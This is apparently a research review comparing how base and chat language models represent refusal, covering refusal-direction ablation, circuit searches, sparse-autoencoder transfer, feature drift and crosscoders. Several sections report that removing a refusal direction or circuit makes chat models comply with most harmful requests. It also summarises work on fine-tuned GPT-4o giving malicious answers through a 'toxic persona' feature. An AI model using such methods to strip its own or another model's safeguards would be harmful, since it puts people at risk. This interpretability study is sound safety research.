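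A second reply concerned Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public dataset, the Pile, and refused 13% of harmful requests. That rate is low, but it rules out hidden safety tuning as a general explanation. When the prompt also included Vicuna's standard introduction, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, often saying it was unable to comply. Without the refusal rate for harmless requests with the same prompt, it is hard to know how many of these refusals were related to harm.

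Another commenter guessed that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that" are extremely common on the web. This would explain where a base model learns the words, and it fits the incompetent refusals of LLaMA 1 and Pythia, but it doesn't explain why harmful requests triggered refusals 16 times as often as harmless ones. A different commenter explained that difference better, arguing that in ordinary writing an assistant who receives a harmful instruction often refuses, so a refusal is a likely continuation. Someone added that the model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman".

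There is good evidence that, as this view implies, a base model's refusal rate depends heavily on what kind of text the prompt resembles. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested short openings for the replies of an Olmo base model. Two openings that differed only in punctuation and spacing led to harmful answers 42.4% and 0.2% of the time. A third made the model refuse harmless requests as well, such as how to stop a Python process. Rates also differ greatly between models. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), base models from the Qwen, LLaMA and Ministral families refused 97.5%, 47.5% and 29.5% of 200 direct harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues warned against reading too much into the exact rates, so the 48% is best treated as an average over three models and a few prompt formats.

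### Does the base direction work in the chat model?

For Qwen and Gemma, Kissane and colleagues intervened only on the base models, showing that the chat model's direction controls refusal in the base model. If tuning had merely strengthened an existing mechanism, the base model's direction should also control refusal in the chat model. They tested this in Vicuna, where removing Vicuna's own direction reduced refusals but removing the base model's direction did not.

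Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran the missing test on Llama 3.1 8B and on the same Qwen and Gemma models. The table shows the share of requests each chat model refused.

| Chat model | Test | No change | Chat model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | removed, harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | removed, harmful requests | 98% | 0% | 87% |
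| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | removed, harmful requests | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | added, harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | added, harmless requests | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | added, harmless requests | 3% | 68% | 27% |

The base direction has very little effect in Llama and Gemma. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version has limited use in the chat model. They count Qwen as a failure too, which seems wrong because only its addition test result is weak. Removing the base direction cuts Qwen's refusals by 72 percentage points, compared with 81 for the chat model's own direction.

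Qwen and Gemma, which Kissane and colleagues grouped together, therefore behave differently. In Qwen, removing the refusal direction found in either the base or the chat model reduces refusals in the other, which fits their account. In Gemma, the chat model's direction controls the base model's refusals, but the base model's direction hardly affects the chat model's. Qwen's developers also describe including instruction data in pretraining, so the clearest evidence of a shared mechanism may come from the less typical base model. This is only a suspicion, because it rests on a single Qwen model.

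The method doesn't seem to be at fault. Du and colleagues used the same method to find directions for whether a statement is true or false, and those from the Llama base model worked as well in the chat model as the chat model's own. For Gemma, they also took both refusal directions from the same layer and token position, so a difference in layer or position can't explain the result.

Transfer could work only one way if the base and chat directions partly overlap. Removing a direction removes only the part of a signal that lies along it. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, removing the base direction leaves a share $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of any signal along the chat direction. Even at $c = 0.3$, about 95% of the signal remains. So small a loss might not affect a chat model that refuses firmly, but a partial overlap might be enough to stop a base model's refusals, which are less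 consistent. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would reconcile the two sets of results for Gemma.

Llama 3.1's base model refused 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own refusal direction, as found by the standard method, lowered this only to 17%. As in LLaMA 1, the base model's refusals don't seem to depend on that direction, so there may have been little for tuning to strengthen.

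Du and colleagues also tested a second chat version of Llama 3.1, made from the same base model by supervised fine-tuning on a public dataset. Removing this version's refusal direction from Meta's chat model cut refusals from 98% to 36%. Although the two chat versions were tuned differently, this direction affected Meta's model far more than the base model's direction did. Tuning on refusals may therefore produce partly similar directions whatever the dataset, and some of what they share may be absent from the base model.

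*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) supports this with evidence from the OLMo family, whose developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training. It found little refusal in the base checkpoint, and removing the refusal direction had almost no effect there. A working direction was present after supervised fine-tuning and stayed closely aligned with the final one through the later stages.

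*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) followed an early version of the refusal direction through 13 checkpoints late in pretraining. Its cosine similarity to the direction that eventually controlled refusal stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, an angle of more than 80 degrees. That is still well above chance, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.01 or 0.02. The paper concludes that models build the control for refusal during chat tuning. On this evidence, the base model may contribute some of the final direction, but not most of it.

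### More than one refusal circuit

All these tests look for a single direction, but a base model could have a refusal mechanism that no single direction captures. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead searched for circuits, which are small sets of components that can produce a behaviour together. They froze each model's weights and learned which neurons in its MLP layers to switch on or off. The search rewarded finding a small set of neurons that refused harmful requests on its own and whose removal left a network that complied with them.

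Before any safety tuning of their own, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and a Mistral 7B model refused 48%, 35% and 16% of a set of harmful requests, respectively. The Mistral figure probably doesn't describe a base model, because the paper's appendix labels that model as the instruction-tuned version. In each model, the search found a circuit with less than 1% of the parameters that refused every harmful request when it ran alone. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the search trained the circuit to refuse, and a circuit that refused all requests, harmless ones included, would also score 100%.

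Switching the circuit off in the otherwise intact model is a better test. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, this cut Llama's refusal rate from 55% to zero, while switching off an equally large random set of neurons cut it only to 38%. In Qwen, switching off the circuit cut the rate from 61% to below 1%, but switching off random neurons also cut it to 23%, so general damage to the model may account for much of the drop. At least in Llama, some of the mechanism for refusal seems to exist before chat tuning.

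However, when Yu and colleagues repeated the search from scratch on a single checkpoint, they got different circuits that each reproduced the refusals. On average, only 26% of the neurons found in at least one of two circuits were in both. If the two circuits are the same size, each shares about 41% of its neurons with the other.

They also tracked a circuit in Llama through the early steps of safety tuning, starting each search from the previous result. After several steps, its overlap with the original had fallen to about 60%. This is not clear evidence that the mechanism changed, since two independent searches on the same unchanged model overlap even less. It is hard to say whether tuning strengthened the refusal mechanism or replaced it, because a single model can contain several sets of neurons that would each qualify as one.

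## Does successful transfer mean that chat tuning adds nothing new?

Successful transfer doesn't show that chat tuning adds nothing new. In their July 2024 report, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane and colleagues inferred from reconstruction scores that the residual streams of base and chat models are often very similar, and that researchers can probably use base SAEs to interpret and steer chat models without training new ones. They left open how many features (the concepts that latents are meant to capture) tuning keeps, modifies, adds or deletes. Later work supports a weaker version of both conclusions. The two models' activations are close on most tokens, and a base SAE can represent much of what tuning changes. But an SAE trained on web text can represent refusal poorly even if it scores well on average, and direct comparisons of the two models have found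 latents that matter only in the chat model.

A dictionary can transfer even when the activations are not similar. An SAE trained on the Pile, for example, can reconstruct the very different activations from legal text and Python code. So a base SAE could do well on a chat model because tuning barely moved the activations, or because it moved them along directions that the dictionary already contains. Tuning could also have added new directions that make up little of the average activation.

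### Low loss but a worse fit

For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Nearly all are base SAEs, but the team also trained chat SAEs for three layers of the 9B model. They trained both kinds on the same pretraining documents, formatting each document as a user message for the chat SAEs. They then tested both kinds on 1,024 replies from the chat model.

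The base SAEs increased the loss by a small amount, only slightly more than the chat SAEs did. As in Mistral, the two differed more in the share of variance they left unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues guess that tuning mostly "re-weights" features from the base model and adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction.

The guess would explain why the fit worsens more than the loss does, but Kissane et al. did not test it. The comparison may also understate what tuning added. Neither kind of SAE was trained on real conversations, so both could lack latents for features that appear only in conversation.

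A small effect on average loss can also hide a large effect on behaviour. Suppose a new feature matters only for the first five tokens of a 500-token reply, and those tokens determine whether the model refuses. If an SAE left this feature out and raised the loss on each of those tokens by 2, the average loss over the reply would rise by only 0.02.

### Feature drift

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that transfer works because tuning reuses the base model's features in new contexts. On this view, the base dictionary still fits the chat model, but different latents are active. They trained base SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B, at three depths in each model. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token, here 100 of 65,536.

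Switching from web text to chat text within the base model raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. As in Kissane and colleagues' Mistral results, the kind of text mattered more than the model. For the Qwen SAEs, unexplained variance rose very little at either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversation data in Qwen's pretraining.

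To find out whether similar activations explain the good fit, they ran each pair of models on the same 10 million tokens of web text. The cosine similarity between the base and chat activations was below 0.9, an angle of more than 26 degrees, on 13.0% of tokens in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late layers (medians across the six models). In a typical model, then, more than 80% of tokens fall within that angle, and similarity can explain most of the transfer. The case for drift rests on the other tokens, for which Galichin and colleagues calculated two ratios. The first is the explained ratio:

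$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, \text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}}))}{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, x_{\text{base}})}$$

One measure divides the base SAE's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. An SAE that returned the base activation would score 1. The scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base SAE can reproduce a good part of what tuning changed, but substantial error remains. Some of it is the error any SAE makes, and some could come from directions that chat tuning added. A chat SAE's score on the same tokens would help separate the two, but the paper doesn't give one.

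The intersection ratio compares the sets of active latents:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|}$$

The Jaccard similarity between the two models' sets of active latents ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each set had 100 latents, so the models shared between 18 and 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues take this as evidence that tuning reallocates existing features.

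Part of the low overlap may be noise. It was measured only on tokens selected because their activations differed, so some turnover was to be expected. In a TopK SAE, a small shift can move latents near the cut-off in or out of the active set, and the overlap ratio gives a barely active latent the same weight as the strongest one. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes a related problem with controlled text edits, where the change in the set of active latents did not match human judgments of the change in meaning.

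A good control would be the overlap between two activations from the same model that differ by a similar angle, such as the activations for the same word in two similar sentences. Even the overlap on tokens with similar activations would help. The paper reports neither, so it is unclear how much of the turnover comes from a change in what the model represents.

Variation between SAE training runs can't be responsible, because Galichin and colleagues applied the same SAE to both models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that separate training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries, which would be a serious problem for matching a base SAE's latents with a chat SAE's.

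Their study of refusal is more convincing because it includes interventions. In Gemma 2 2B, they listed the base-SAE latents that were more active on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, first in the chat model and then in the base model. They then used the top 64 latents from each list separately to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. The chat model's list reached a cosine similarity of 0.51 with that direction, and the base model's list reached 0.34. Combining 64 random directions would typically reach less than 0.17 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Only 5 latents were in the top 64 of both lists.

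Removing the approximation built from the chat model's list worked as well as removing the true refusal direction. It reduced the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the approximation built from the base model's list reduced it to about 70%. Adding the chat model's version made the model refuse about half of harmless requests, while adding the base model's version had almost no effect.

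Directions from the base dictionary are therefore enough to control refusal in this chat model. That doesn't rule out new directions, because the search could only choose from the base dictionary, and the best 64 latents account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The low overlap between the lists is also hard to interpret, because Galichin and colleagues used Gemma's chat template for the chat model and plain text for the base model, so the lists reflect formatting as well as tuning.

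### What an average score leaves out

Later in 2024, Kissane and colleagues themselves encountered the limits of average scores. They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of the Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat model, with the same settings and 400 million tokens each. They trained one on the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations between people and various chatbots. The standard scores on chat text were fairly close. The Pile SAE explained 75.4% of the variance and the LmSys SAE 81.2%, and both recovered 95–96% of the loss.

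The difference was far larger for the refusal direction. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate this direction better than a single latent from the LmSys SAE did. That latent was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. Removing its direction from the model prevented slightly more refusals than removing the refusal direction did. The most similar latent in the Pile SAE was often active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and seemed to represent references to harm in general. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are so rare in the Pile that an SAE with 32,768 latents benefits little from having one for them.

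Kissane et al. then trained base SAEs on the same two datasets, the Pile and LmSys. The base SAE trained on LmSys reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction more faithfully than the chat SAE trained on the Pile did. This supports the idea that tuning reuses existing directions, because that base SAE was not trained on the chat model's activations. The evidence comes from one small model, though, and Qwen's pretraining may have included instruction data.

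The result also weakens the claim that researchers can simply reuse base SAEs. The SAEs in the original transfer experiments were also trained on the Pile, so they could have been poor tools for studying refusal despite their high scores. This evidence suggests that a base SAE is a reasonable substitute for a chat SAE if the base SAE's training data includes conversations.

A good reconstruction doesn't establish that an SAE's directions are the ones the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and set their decoder directions at random beforehand. With these directions frozen, an SAE still explained 58% of the variance. When each direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, the SAE explained 79%, close to the 85% for an ordinary SAE of the same design. In another design, latents restricted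 in this way were nearly as easy to describe in words as ordinary ones, scoring 0.88 on an automated test compared with 0.90.

They also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared far more often than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions. TopK, the design used for the feature-drift results, recovered 43%. All four mainly recovered the most frequent directions. An SAE is therefore most likely to miss features that are rare in web text, such as one for harmful instructions, and missing such a feature would barely change the average score.

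Despite these results, successful transfer is good evidence that tuning left most of the geometry of the activations intact. Korznikov and colleagues still trained the rest of each SAE on the activations it had to reconstruct, whereas a base SAE gets no training on the chat model. The failure in Gemma v1 2B also shows how badly a mismatched SAE can do. Successful transfer is much weaker evidence that the base SAE's latents correspond to the concepts the chat model uses.

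### Latents specific to the chat model

An SAE trained on pretraining data can still reveal what later training changed, provided the relevant feature already existed. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) relied on this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to study versions of GPT-4o that gave malicious answers on many topics after fine-tuning on bad advice in a single field. They trained an SAE on a sample of GPT-4o's pretraining data and applied it to the chat-tuned model before and after this fine-tuning.

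They picked out the 1,000 latents, of the SAE's 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most and tested how each affected the model's answers. The most influential was a "toxic persona" latent, which in pretraining text was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned versions.

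This is a practical success for transfer and shows that fine-tuning can greatly change behaviour by amplifying an existing feature. But Wang and colleagues warn that their fine-tuning was brief and that longer training might require a crosscoder.

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. From both models' activations on the same token, it computes a single list of strengths $f_j$, but it has a separate direction for each model:

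$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If a latent helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations, training should shrink its base direction towards zero. Researchers therefore interpreted latents with a base direction near zero, called "chat-only" latents, as concepts that tuning had introduced.

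Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most of these latents were false positives. They trained a crosscoder of the original design on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In that design, each latent has one direction per model, and an L1 penalty on the lengths of both can make a shared concept look chat-only in two ways. If the concept is weaker in the base model but still present, the penalty can push its base direction to zero. The concept can also be split into one latent for the chat model and different latents for the base model, since the penalty is no higher than for a shared latent. Some chat-only latents pointed in exactly the same direction as a base-only latent.

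Minder and colleagues tested for such cases by measuring how well each latent's chat direction could explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest latents, 100 per token on average, and has no penalty on length. It produced fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed. Several related to refusal, with separate latents for dangerous instructions and hostile stereotypes. Others responded to questions about the model's feelings or to false statements by the user.

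These latents also affect what the chat model writes. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model, added the contributions of selected latents, and measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's usual ones. They took the 3,176 latents with the largest difference in length between the two directions and split them in half. Near the start of the reply, where the gap was more than three times as large as over the whole reply, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of it and the other half closed 6%. Lieberum and colleagues' guess that chat-specific features matter little for next-token prediction may therefore hold on average but fail for the opening words.

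About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, which mark where each turn begins and ends. Using the chat model's activations only at those tokens, and the base model's everywhere else, closed the gap at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents.

Even the latents that passed the check may not represent new concepts. Suppose the base model has a direction for harm that is active on harmful words, and tuning makes it active at the end of the user's message as well. At that token, the direction would be present in the chat model's activation but not in the base model's, so the crosscoder could classify it as chat-only. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this case from a concept learned during tuning. Galichin and colleagues call this kind of change drift, so the two sets of results are compatible. One way to tell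 new features from reused ones would be to look for the chat-only directions in a base-model dictionary trained on plenty of conversations.

The number of chat-only latents also depends on the cutoff researchers choose. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), a latent's direction for one model almost never has a length of exactly zero in a standard crosscoder, so researchers select latents with a length close to zero. The paper proposes reserving part of the dictionary for each model and setting the other model's directions to zero in that part. This should make differences easier to find, but it can't measure how much tuning added, because researchers set the number of exclusive latents in advance.

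The answer may also depend on the type of tuning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses a single crosscoder to compare the base Qwen3-4B model with a version tuned on example replies and another tuned by reinforcement learning. The version tuned on examples had many latents largely specific to it, while the one tuned by reinforcement learning had far fewer and mostly changed the weight of shared features. The same pattern appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B. Developers often use both methods to make a chat model, so the share of chat-specific features could vary considerably between models.
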